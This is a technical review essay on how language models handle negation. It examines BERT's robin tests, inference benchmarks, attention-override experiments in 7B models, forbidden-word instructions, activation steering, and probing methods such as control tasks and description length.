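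The probabilities that BERT gives to the next word are more fairly compared with the N400, or with the word that people write in the gap, than with the students' truth ratings, which, unlike the N400, are considered answers. The students rated the unnatural true denials 4.8 out of 5 for truth, so they knew what the sentences meant. Their ratings are a better match for what a model says when someone asks it directly whether a sentence is true. The oddness of the denials is therefore a good excuse for BERT's gap-filling errors, but a weaker one for a recent model that answers a direct question wrongly.

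They do not fully excuse gap-filling either, because the human evidence is mixed. Nieuwland and Kuperberg caution that "robin" is much more closely associated with "bird" than with "tree", whereas their own word pairs were more evenly matched, and that the studies also differed in other ways. Haase and colleagues evened out the association by using German sentences about famous people, such as "George Clooney is not a singer" and "George Clooney is not an actor". The N400 still did not reflect whether the negated sentences were true and, if anything, leaned slightly the wrong way, though not significantly.

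Making a denial useful doesn't always help. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words, so "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess. The N400 was still no different for the negation. But in *Contrary to Expectations*, people reading short stories found a denial easier to process when the story had strongly suggested the thing denied, such as that an active boy's T-shirt would be dirty.

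People also have this difficulty when they don't have to judge whether a sentence is true. In an experiment in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, participants only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture. They still responded faster after false negated sentences than after true ones.

More recent tests still use odd wording. Yoon and colleagues checked that their negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" A reader might even think the "not" was a mistake.

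### Tests with very few sentences

Ettinger's robin test uses only 18 nouns. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Life after BERT* (2022) that sets this small have very little statistical power. They ran the same items on other models, and of these only a compressed version of BERT got every negated sentence wrong. BERT's complete failure was therefore not typical of models from that period.

Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, built two bigger test sets. They made 770 sentence pairs from a template and lists of categories, and another 750 pairs from sentences written by GPT-3. They kept 1,500 of GPT-3's 12,000 sentences and discarded the rest, mostly because they were duplicates. They tested 22 models. In the table, "accuracy" is how often the right word was among a model's top five predictions for an affirmative sentence, and "changed" is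 how often its top prediction was different for the negated sentence.

| Model | Accuracy, 18 pairs | Accuracy, 770 pairs | Accuracy, 750 pairs | Changed, 18 pairs | Changed, 770 pairs | Changed, 750 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 100% | 58.4% | 55.3% | 16.7% | 53.5% | 35.9% |
| Larger BERT | 100% | 65.1% | 53.8% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 94.4% | 63.4% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 69.5% |
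| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 65.9% | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the larger sets, most models looked worse at affirmative sentences and more responsive to "not". Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that the small set had skewed earlier findings, which is plausible, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Their measure of responsiveness, "sensitivity", counts any change in a model's top word, unlike Zhou and colleagues' measure of the same name, so a model would get credit for switching from "bird" to "robin". A model with low confidence in the category also changes its top word easily, and the lower accuracy suggests that the models had less confidence on the new items. The study had no control word such as "very" to rule out this explanation.

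Chance may also explain part of the rise. The larger BERT changed its top word in 6 of the 18 original pairs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 59%. Both of its later figures fall within that range. The smaller BERT changed its top word in 3 of the 18 pairs, which gives an interval of about 4% to 41%, so only its later figure of 53.5% is clearly higher.

More importantly, Shivagunde and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the negated sentences, so they did not retest Ettinger's main result. That result is also less fragile than one might expect from only 18 sentences. If BERT's true accuracy on such sentences were 20%, and the items were independent, it would miss all 18 less than 2% of the time.

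Adding sentences does not always make a test much better. The template set has only 23 different target words and had almost no power to tell the two best models apart. The GPT-3 set is slightly smaller but has 63 target words, and it could tell them apart easily. Size also doesn't explain every difference between the sets. All four versions of GPT-2 scored 0% on the 18 original affirmative sentences (figures taken from Lialin and colleagues) and 48% to 64% on the template ones. Chance could hardly produce that gap, even with so few original sentences, so the sentences or the scoring probably differed in some other way.

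People did not find the new sets easy either. When two people completed 100 sentences from each, they gave the expected word 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set. The best model's top word matched the expected one about 40% of the time on both sets. Since people matched the answer key only about half the time, a model's low score on it may not mean much.

Larger test sets can also show that a model's knowledge of the categories was already weak. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by Ravichander and colleagues in which BERT's accuracy on 576 nouns fell from 68% to 44% just because the nouns were plural. If a model is that unreliable about what a robin is, its answers to negated statements about robins are hard to interpret.

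The small size of negation tests is now a weak explanation for models' failures. Yoon and colleagues' benchmark has 105,048 examples and covers "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", and current models still fail on it.

### Benchmarks in which "not" hardly matters

The faults so far are mostly in tests built specifically for negation, but researchers have also judged models' grasp of negation from general benchmarks, especially those for natural language inference. In this task, a model is given two sentences and labels the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. For example, "The man is not awake" follows from "A man is asleep on a bench".

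Negation is rare in these datasets and often doesn't affect the correct label, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). Gubelmann and Handschuh cite a 2020 study by Hossain and colleagues, which found that a model could ignore negation on many of the datasets without losing much accuracy. For example, if 3% of items contain a negation and it affects the label in a third of those, a model that ignores every "not" loses at most one percentage point. A 90% overall score therefore wouldn't show whether the model can handle negation.

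The datasets also contain a misleading clue. *Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods* (2024) cites three studies that found an association between negation words and the label "contradiction". This is not surprising, since adding "not" to a sentence is an easy way to contradict it. A model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, and this answer will often be right. The model will then get the sleeping man example wrong, because there the negated sentence follows from the first.

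Fixing the test lowered models' scores in this case. Hossain and colleagues wrote new pairs of sentences in which the negation matters, and *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reports that the best models of the time did poorly on them. These low scores do not prove that the models lack a representation of negation either. Researchers usually train a model on inference data before testing it, and if the model learns from that data to link "not" with contradiction, this shortcut could hide an ability it already had.

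### Which faults change the verdict

Two corrections to the tests have clearly changed a conclusion, and both made the models look worse. The "very" control removed the evidence that the larger BERT understands negation, and inference items in which the negation matters revealed a weakness that ordinary benchmarks did not detect.

The evidence for putting the facts into the context is weaker than it first appears. The smaller BERT still did poorly, so competition from stored facts was not its only problem. The larger RoBERTa did well, but Gubelmann and Handschuh themselves note that the earlier, more pessimistic studies had not tested RoBERTa. Lialin and colleagues found it sensitive to negation even on Ettinger's bare sentences, so the better result may be due to the model rather than the new test.

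The remaining faults are real, but their effect on the verdict is still mostly suspected rather than shown. BERT did far better on natural denials than on unnatural ones, but Ettinger's explanation, that BERT's training text contained more sentences like the natural ones, has not been ruled out. Unequal answer sets can lead a model with good probabilities to a wrong answer, but they cannot explain failures on yes-or-no questions. Small item sets made the early estimates unreliable, but nobody has yet shown that BERT passes a larger version of the robin test.

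## The case that models represent negation but override it

Even on better tests, such as yes-or-no questions, models get some answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues attempted the two steps needed to show that override causes these errors. They tried to find the negated meaning inside the model, and to show that weakening whatever opposes it makes the model answer correctly.

### Sensitive and wrong at the same time

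Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions by hand, had GPT-4 produce 81 more, and phrased each in four ways, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. One affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated version replaces "indeed" with "not". For each pair they compared two one-word answers, here "frog" and "dog". They tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, before instruction tuning.

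Their measures depend on how far "dog" leads "frog" or, in general, how far the right answer to the negated prompt leads the right answer to the affirmative one. For any prompt *P*:

*D*(*P*) = logit of "dog" after *P* − logit of "frog" after *P*

If *P*₊ is the affirmative prompt and *P*₋ the negated one, the measures are:

| Measure | Share of pairs in which |
|---|---|
| Affirmative accuracy | *D*(*P*₊) < 0 |
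| Negated accuracy | *D*(*P*₋) > 0 |
| Sensitivity | *D*(*P*₋) > *D*(*P*₊) |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "frog" has a logit of 18 and "dog" 12 after the affirmative prompt, so *D* is −6. After the negated prompt, the logits are 15 and 14, so *D* is −1. The pair counts as sensitive because *D* rose, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong because *D* is below zero. Adding "not" reduced the advantage of "frog" from about 400 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, which is a large effect but not large enough to make "dog" more likely than "frog".

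Many real pairs followed this pattern. The six models scored 92% to 97% on affirmative prompts and 45% to 58% on negated ones, with a sensitivity of 95% to 98%. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.5% of the negated prompts wrong, yet "not" moved its preference in the right direction in all but 2.6% of pairs. So in at least 94% of its errors, the negation moved its preference in the right direction but too little to correct the answer.

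These scores leave open the possibility that "not" merely erases a model's preference, and Zhou and colleagues' control does not address it. They replaced the two answers in each pair with arbitrary tokens, measured the average change in *D*, and repeated this 500 times. The change was larger for the real answers every time, which shows that "not" affects the relevant answers more than random words. But a model in which "not" only weakened the leading answer would also pass this test, because random tokens have no lead for "not" to reduce.

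The word "indeed" is another complication because it may strengthen "frog" in the affirmative prompt. Some of the difference between the prompts would then come from "indeed" rather than "not". Kletz and colleagues' comparison with "very" showed how much an ordinary extra word can affect the results. An affirmative prompt with no added word would help to separate the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that models lean towards the affirmative answer rather than guess. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then rose and levelled off, much like the U-shaped curves for model size. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50%, so the early copies must have favoured the affirmative answer. The argument is weaker for the finished model, which scored 54%.

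### From "not gas" to "solid"

Evidence about meaning has to come from inside the models. Zhou and colleagues used two common methods. The logit lens applies the network's final step, which produces logits, to activations from partway through the network to show which words they favour at that point. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for example from the affirmative prompt into the negated one, to test whether they affect the answer.

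Their account of Llama 3.1 8B has four steps:

1. In the early layers, attention copies information about "not" to the phrase it negates, such as "gas".
2. In the middle layers, attention carries the combined result to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. When the researchers disabled attention in a few layers around layer 14, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply.
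3. The output of these middle layers favours words that fit the negated phrase. The logit lens showed "solid" for "not gas", "inland" for "not located near the ocean" and "America" for "not in Asia".
4. MLPs in later layers, roughly 17 to 25, turn this into specific answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component of an MLP's output promoted "Windows".

The evidence for the first two steps is good, because a classifier can detect "not" at the negated word and disabling the middle layers substantially hurts performance. The evidence for the fourth step is more of an illustration. Zhou and colleagues manually examined about 20 prompts, with around 50 MLP components for each, and found 13 components they could interpret, in 8 of the prompts.

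The third step matters most for the override explanation, because there the model would represent the meaning of "not gas" and not just the word "not". To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the ten words that attention favoured most at each of nine layers and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out any related to the negated phrase. It found at least one related word in more than 80% of prompts.

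That sounds impressive, but ten words at nine layers make 90 chances per prompt. If each word has a probability *p* of looking relevant by accident, and the words are independent, the chance of at least one match is:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁰

This is 60% when *p* is 1% and 80% when *p* is 1.8%. The true figure would differ because the words are not independent, as neighbouring layers often give similar ones, but an accidental match rate of only a few percent could account for the whole result. Such a rate is plausible because almost any animal fits "not an amphibian", and the instructions to gpt-oss-120b gave "Remaining" as an example of a word that fits "not biodegradable".

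The same problem affects the comparison between building a negated meaning and suppressing the original one. Zhou and colleagues also looked at the words that attention pushed down most, and found one related to the original phrase in just over 30% of prompts. They concluded that building the negated meaning plays the larger role. But far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so accidental matches would be more common for the negated phrase.

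The matches peaked at layer 14, near the layers whose removal did the most damage, which is hard to attribute to chance. Still, attention at that layer may produce more words on the topic whether or not the prompt is negated. Running the same check on the affirmative prompts would settle this. If "solid" came up about as often after "indeed a gas", its appearance after the negated prompts would not be evidence that the model represents the negated meaning.

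### Switching off late attention

To find what opposes the negation, Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers. Inactive attention heads tend to focus on the first token of the text, called the "attention sink". The researchers forced heads into this inactive state by restricting them to the first token and the current one. The heads could then bring in nothing new from the rest of the prompt, while the MLPs kept working. This intervention is relatively mild, because at the last token 64% to 80% of these models' attention already went to those two positions.

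They did this for every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, tried different starting points, and reported the best.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention off | Best starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
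| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

Removing part of a network usually makes it perform worse, so an improvement is good evidence that the removed part was hurting performance on this task. The improvement would also be hard to explain if "not" had only erased the model's preference, because the later layers would then have had no right answer to override. Zhou and colleagues call the harmful heads "shortcut" heads because they seem to promote whatever usually goes with "amphibian", regardless of the "not".

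The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported the result. With 648 prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or up to 4 if the four phrasings of a question tend to succeed or fail together. The best of about 30 independent attempts would beat the average by roughly two standard errors, or 4 to 8 points, by luck alone. The attempts here were far from independent, because starting at layer 17 is almost the same as starting at layer 18, so the real inflation should be smaller. It could still account for a fair part of the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models, but not for most of the 15 to 21 points in the others. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the rest would remove this source of inflation.

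Disabling attention could also help simply because a model that loses its information about amphibians may fall back on the more common word, and "dog" is more common than "frog". Affirmative accuracy stayed close to its original level at the best layer, so the models had not lost that information altogether. But a slight shift towards common words could still change the answer in close negated cases without changing it in affirmative ones, where the right answer usually has a bigger lead.

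Even if the results are correct, they leave much of the failure unexplained. Llama's accuracy is 44.7 points lower on negated prompts than on affirmative ones, and disabling late attention recovers 17.3 of those points. Across the six models, disabling it recovers between 22% and 41% of the difference. About a third of negated prompts still get wrong answers. In those cases, other components may be overriding the negation, or the model may never have computed the correct meaning.

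### Similar conflicts in other models

If override is common, the same kind of conflict should appear on other tasks. To look for it, Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is ___", together with an instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the forbidden word without the instruction. With the instruction, the model still used the word in 5% of attempts when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more.

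The override account predicts this pattern, since a stronger original answer should be harder to suppress. But among prompts where the forbidden word was already very likely, the instruction lowered its probability by an average of 0.90 when the model obeyed and only 0.19 when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the forbidden word to stay likely. Even so, the forbidden word was almost equally likely in both groups without the instruction, so these failures did not come from an unusually strong original answer.

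Rana sorted the failures by how the instruction had changed the forbidden word's probability. In 40% of them, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not enough to prevent the word, which is consistent with override. In 33%, it had little effect. In the other 27%, it had made the word more likely, which also happened in 13% of successes. Mentioning "Paris" can apparently prime the model to produce it, which is a different problem from lacking a representation of "not" or giving it too little weight.

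The components involved also differ from those in Zhou and colleagues' account. In Qwen2.5's last layers, MLPs raised the forbidden word's logit and attention lowered it. The final layer's MLP added 12.4 to the logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. So late attention helped the model avoid the word, but only slightly. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 gained the least of the six models from having its late attention disabled. Models may therefore override negation, but not all through the same mechanism.

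Rana also shows why a pattern found in failures means little until researchers check for it in successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so the pattern doesn't distinguish the two. The match rate of over 80% that Zhou and colleagues found for negated meanings needs a similar comparison.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with instructions like "Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The title refers to a finding in psychology that trying not to think of something can bring it to mind. In eight of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. The ninth, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no effect.

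This is weaker evidence than the comparison with people suggests. The main measure compares the same instruction at different distances, not prompts with and without it. A word that has just appeared is more likely to appear again, so "sheep" might be just as likely after "Do mention sheep".

The researchers' work on individual attention heads is more relevant to whether models override negation. They disabled heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct and found that 27% made the forbidden word more likely, 30% made it less likely and the rest had little effect. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest promoting heads were around layers 12 to 17. Zhou and colleagues found roughly the same order in the closely related Llama 3.1, where negation depends on attention around layer 14 and the harmful heads are around layer 17.

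Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, reported much worse performance, but their measure can count a correct response as a failure. They gave GPT-2 Small 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, and counted a failure whenever the same target word was less likely after the negated text than after the affirmative one. The model failed on 25% of pairs in the best template, about driving vehicles, and on 100% in two others, about capitals and about what people like. But for a fact such as a country's capital, making the word less likely is usually the right response. If "not" makes "France" less likely after "Paris is not the capital of", the model has responded to the negation. A 100% failure rate on capitals could therefore mean that the model is almost perfectly sensitive to negation.

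The study's account of the mechanism has a related problem. Al Mofael and colleagues traced the effect to a few heads in layers 4 to 6 and copied those heads' activations from the affirmative sentence into the negated one. This should have reduced the difference in the target word's probability between the two sentences, but the difference grew. On a separate set of more natural sentences, disabling the heads had a tiny effect in the opposite direction, lowering the average score from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads clearly affect the output, but it is hard to tell whether they process negation. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that GPT-2 Small does not encode logical negation at all.

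### Newer models and an odd question

Most of these models are old or small. Yoon and colleagues tested more recent ones on facts, logic puzzles and questions about images. The repetition rates below cover only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

| Model | Repeated its answer to the negated question | Correct on the original questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 39.3% |
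| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 44.8% |

Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, contrary to the old pattern of larger models doing worse. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are widely used commercial models, but they are not the strongest of late 2026. Yoon and colleagues do not say whether those two could reason before answering, and extended reasoning sharply reduced the same kind of error in Kim and colleagues' experiments. So the results are best read as showing what models do when they answer quickly.

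The other difficulty is the odd wording, since Yoon and colleagues never rejected a question for that reason. A model trained to be helpful could take the "not" in the question about Spain for a typo and answer "Madrid", which would then be a sensible guess about what the user wanted.

Evidence from inside the models cannot easily rule this out, because a model that overrides "not" would also show a weak response to it. Tasks with more normal wording provide better evidence. "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians" is an ordinary way to begin a list, and Zhou and colleagues' models often failed on prompts of this kind. Rana's instruction not to use a certain word is also hard to mistake for a typing error, but if the forbidden word is the only correct answer, such as "Paris", the model cannot both follow the instruction and answer correctly.

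Strange wording is not the only cause of these failures, but it may explain many of those in Yoon and colleagues' test. Their figures of 37% to 71% are not a reliable measure of how often current models misread ordinary negation. Testing people on the same questions would give a fairer idea of what to expect.

### Weak negation or a strong original answer

Yoon and colleagues traced negation through Gemma 3 12B by patching one route at a time. In the early layers, information about "not" moved mostly to the words that specify the kind of answer wanted, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers, it moved from those words and others in the prompt to the last token. Reversing the direct route from "not" to the last token undid only 1.3% of the change in the model's preference, compared with 21.9% for the route from words like "the capital of". *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate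 study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also found that negation first merges with information about the relation and then moves to the last token.

Negation changes the activations in much the same way whatever the question. Yoon and colleagues took the difference between the activations for each negated question and its original, and compared each difference with the average. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, reached 0.85. Researchers have also looked for a shared direction for truth.

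Subtracting the average difference restored many of Gemma's original answers but worked less well in some other models. At the layers chosen for a direct comparison, subtraction raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3 12B, from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3 4B and from 1% to 12% in Qwen3.5. In Llama 3.1, the share stayed at 20%. Subtraction worked better at earlier layers in Llama, but a single direction for negation does not seem equally important in every model.

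The failures involved a weaker response to negation. This may be because some questions are harder than others, which the researchers could partly check by comparing answers to the same question. For 150 questions, Gemma gave a new answer with some forms of negation and repeated the original with others. Even within these questions, an attention head that helps retrieve the original answer gave 16.2% of its attention to words like "Spain" when the model failed and 8.5% when it succeeded.

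Models also repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, though the pattern varied between models. However, Yoon and colleagues did not find that the original answer received more support in failures through the attention routes they had identified, as would be expected if a strong original answer outweighed the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, those routes made the original answer about 9% more likely in the successful cases and 5% more likely in the failed ones, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the other three models showed stronger support in failures either.

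Support for the original answer may come through other routes, such as the MLPs that Rana found pushing towards forbidden words. On current evidence, however, the failures that Yoon and colleagues report are better described as negation that is too weak than as an original answer that is unusually strong. Both count as override in a broad sense, since the model represents the negation but still gives the original answer. They need different repairs, because disabling the components that support the original answer would not help much if the negation were too weak.

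Strengthening the heads' and neurons' response to negation did help, changing between 33% and 46% of the repeated answers, depending on the model. Doing the same to randomly chosen components changed far fewer. A changed answer is not necessarily a good one, though. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response in cases that Gemma had already got right, both the original answer and the alternative became much less likely, so the neurons were mainly suppressing an answer rather than promoting another.

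### Training a stronger response

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to respond more strongly to negation. Their method exaggerates what the model already does. If *a* stands for the logits after the original question and *n* for those after the negated one, the model learns to produce:

*a* + β(*n* − *a*)

When β is 1, this is the model's normal response to the negated question. The researchers raised β, up to a limit of 20, until some other answer led the original by as much as the original had led the runner-up, so a more confident original answer required a bigger correction. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 20 and "Paris" 15 after the original question (invented numbers). After the negated question, "Madrid" has 17 and "Paris" 16. "Madrid" originally led by 5, so "Paris" now has to lead by 5, which happens when β is 2.5 and the logits become 12.5 for "Madrid" and 17.5 for "Paris".

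After being trained only on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model changed its answer on 97% of new PopQA questions, up from 58%. On the five other sets, which included logic puzzles and images, the rate rose from 47% to 85%. Its average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

This success supports the view that the model already had a usable signal for negation, since otherwise there would have been no response to exaggerate. It is not conclusive, because ordinary training on substitute answers, which does not use that signal, raised the rate on the other five sets just as much, to 87%. But the model trained that way had learned a shortcut. On new PopQA questions, it gave its most common answer for each type of question about 92% of the time, which is enough to avoid "Madrid" in nearly every case without working out why "Madrid" is wrong.

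The new method fails when the model's preferred answer is the one to avoid. In these cases, the original Gemma changed its answer 34% of the time. Ordinary training lowered this to 19%, and the new method reached only 40%. Pushing the model harder away from its original answer therefore solves much of the problem, but not the cases that depend most on identifying exactly what the question excludes.

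### Building a meaning or suppressing an answer

Zhou and colleagues agree with Yoon and colleagues that models process negation in the middle layers, making the original answer less likely and other answers more likely. They disagree about why the other answers become more likely. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model builds a meaning for "not gas", which then leads to "solid". According to Yoon and colleagues, the model suppresses the original answer and promotes whatever it usually gives for that type of question.

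Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the questions. "Not gas" and "not near the ocean" have natural opposites, so a model could learn to link them with "solid" and "inland", as it links "hot" with "cold". "Not the capital of Spain" has no opposite, so the model has to start with all cities and exclude one, and promoting a familiar city is an easy substitute. A few learned opposites would be enough to explain Zhou and colleagues' best examples, even if the model had no general ability to work out what "not" excludes.

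A general ability to handle negation would also require the model to represent which words "not" applies to, and there is little evidence that models do this. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two models ten worked examples of a task and extracted a vector summarising the task from their activations. They then inserted this vector into a prompt with no examples. With the vector, the models picked out the negation word in about 80% to 90% of the cases they could solve with examples, but picked out the words that "not" applies to in at most 50%.

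That does not prove the models lack this information. Marking the words affected by "not" is an unusual exercise, and accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. Even with ten examples, Qwen3 4B was right 76% of the time when it copied out the words and 0% when it had to label each word with a 0 or a 1. A model might use the scope of "not" correctly in a normal sentence without being able to report it.

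A more direct test would keep the type of answer the same and change only what the question rules out, for instance by asking for a planet that is not Mars and then one that is not Venus. The words the model promotes should change with the excluded planet if it builds a meaning, but stay much the same if it suppresses and substitutes. Yoon and colleagues' results come closest to this test and support substitution, because Gemma's preferred substitute stayed much the same whatever the original answer.

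## What a trained probe's success or failure can show

Much of the evidence that models register "not" comes from trained probes. A probe's score depends partly on the classifier, how much data it learned from and where it reads the activations. Researchers nevertheless often take a high score to mean that a model has some piece of information and a low score to mean that it doesn't.

If a probe fails to recover the meaning of a negated phrase, this shows only that this kind of classifier, trained on this much data, did not recover it at this layer and token position. The meaning may be available one token later, or in a form that a more flexible classifier could use. A high score shows that something in the activations correlates with the property, but that may be a surface cue such as the word "not", or the classifier itself may have learned to compute the property.

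### When a surface cue is enough

A probe trained to separate "The soup was good" from "The soup was not good" can score 100% by detecting "not", even if the model does not represent that the soup was bad. Adding "The soup was bad" and "The soup was not bad" makes the test fairer. The probe then has to group "good" with "not bad" and "bad" with "not good". Detecting a single word is no longer enough, because "good", "bad" and "not" each appear equally often in both groups.

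Surface cues are harder to spot in natural text. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) trained probes to detect ambiguous picture captions from BERT's activations. The probes beat the 50% expected from guessing, but so did a classifier that used only weighted word counts. In one comparison, the word-count classifier scored 66% and a probe on BERT's first layer scored 58%. A second probe, for complex sentences, clearly beat the word counts, but it may only have been measuring length, because the complex sentences averaged 25 words and the simple ones 14.

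### Untrained baselines

An untrained baseline is the same architecture with random weights, probed in the same way. Suppose a probe scores 90% on a trained model and 84% on the untrained one, on a task where guessing scores 50%. Training then accounts for only 6 of the 40 points above chance. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, and a probe with enough examples can learn to read the result. This is how a probe on a random network could flag "reunite" as out of place.

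It matters which parts of a baseline model are random. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In the simplest network, the probe scored 83.7% when training started from ready-made word vectors and 60.1% when it started from random ones. Most of what the probe found therefore came from the word vectors. Comparing a trained model with a baseline that keeps ready-made vectors shows what the layers above them learned. To measure what the whole model learned, the baseline's word vectors must be random too.

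Accuracy can also be a poor way to compare the two models. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that it is often barely higher for trained models than for randomly initialised ones. Earlier researchers had to reduce the probe's training data to see a difference, presumably because a classifier with plenty of examples can learn the answer for each word from almost any network.

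### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself. Their main example was labelling words with 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be a verb and "run" always an adjective. Because grammar doesn't help predict these tags, the classifier has to memorise them word by word.

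Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that was not a transformer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
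| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes have similar accuracy on real tags. But the large MLP learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags, was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

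The random labels have to follow a rule that carries over to new examples. If every sentence got its own random label, no classifier could beat chance on new sentences, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance. A control for a negation probe could instead give each subject noun a random label, so all sentences about robins share a label.

A probe is selective if it does much better on the real labels than on random ones, but a selective probe may still rely on surface cues. A small linear probe that cannot memorise thousands of random tags can still learn to detect one common word, so a probe that detected only "not" would look very selective. Researchers can check for this by building the control around the suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning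 will recover an answer when researchers patch them into a run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

Control tasks have also drawn objections. A classifier can memorise a tag for "dog" only if it can identify the word from the activations, so the control score depends on the model as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is why ELMo's first layer looked less selective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although a different check had pointed the other way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that random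 tags are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to learn a property from the activations, as well as the probe's final accuracy. They imagine that one person has the activations and the correct labels, and must send the labels in as few bits as possible to someone who has only the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, almost nothing when *p* is near 100%, and 6.6 bits when *p* is 1%.

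In the version called online coding, the sender divides the labels into *S* blocks. Neither person has a trained probe at first, so the first block costs the full price. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length is:

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*ᵢ₊₁), summed over *i* from 1 to *S* − 1

Here *K* is the number of possible labels and *t*₁ is the number of examples in the first block. The activations and labels in block *i* + 1 are *x*ᵢ₊₁ and *y*ᵢ₊₁, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first *i* blocks assigns to those labels.

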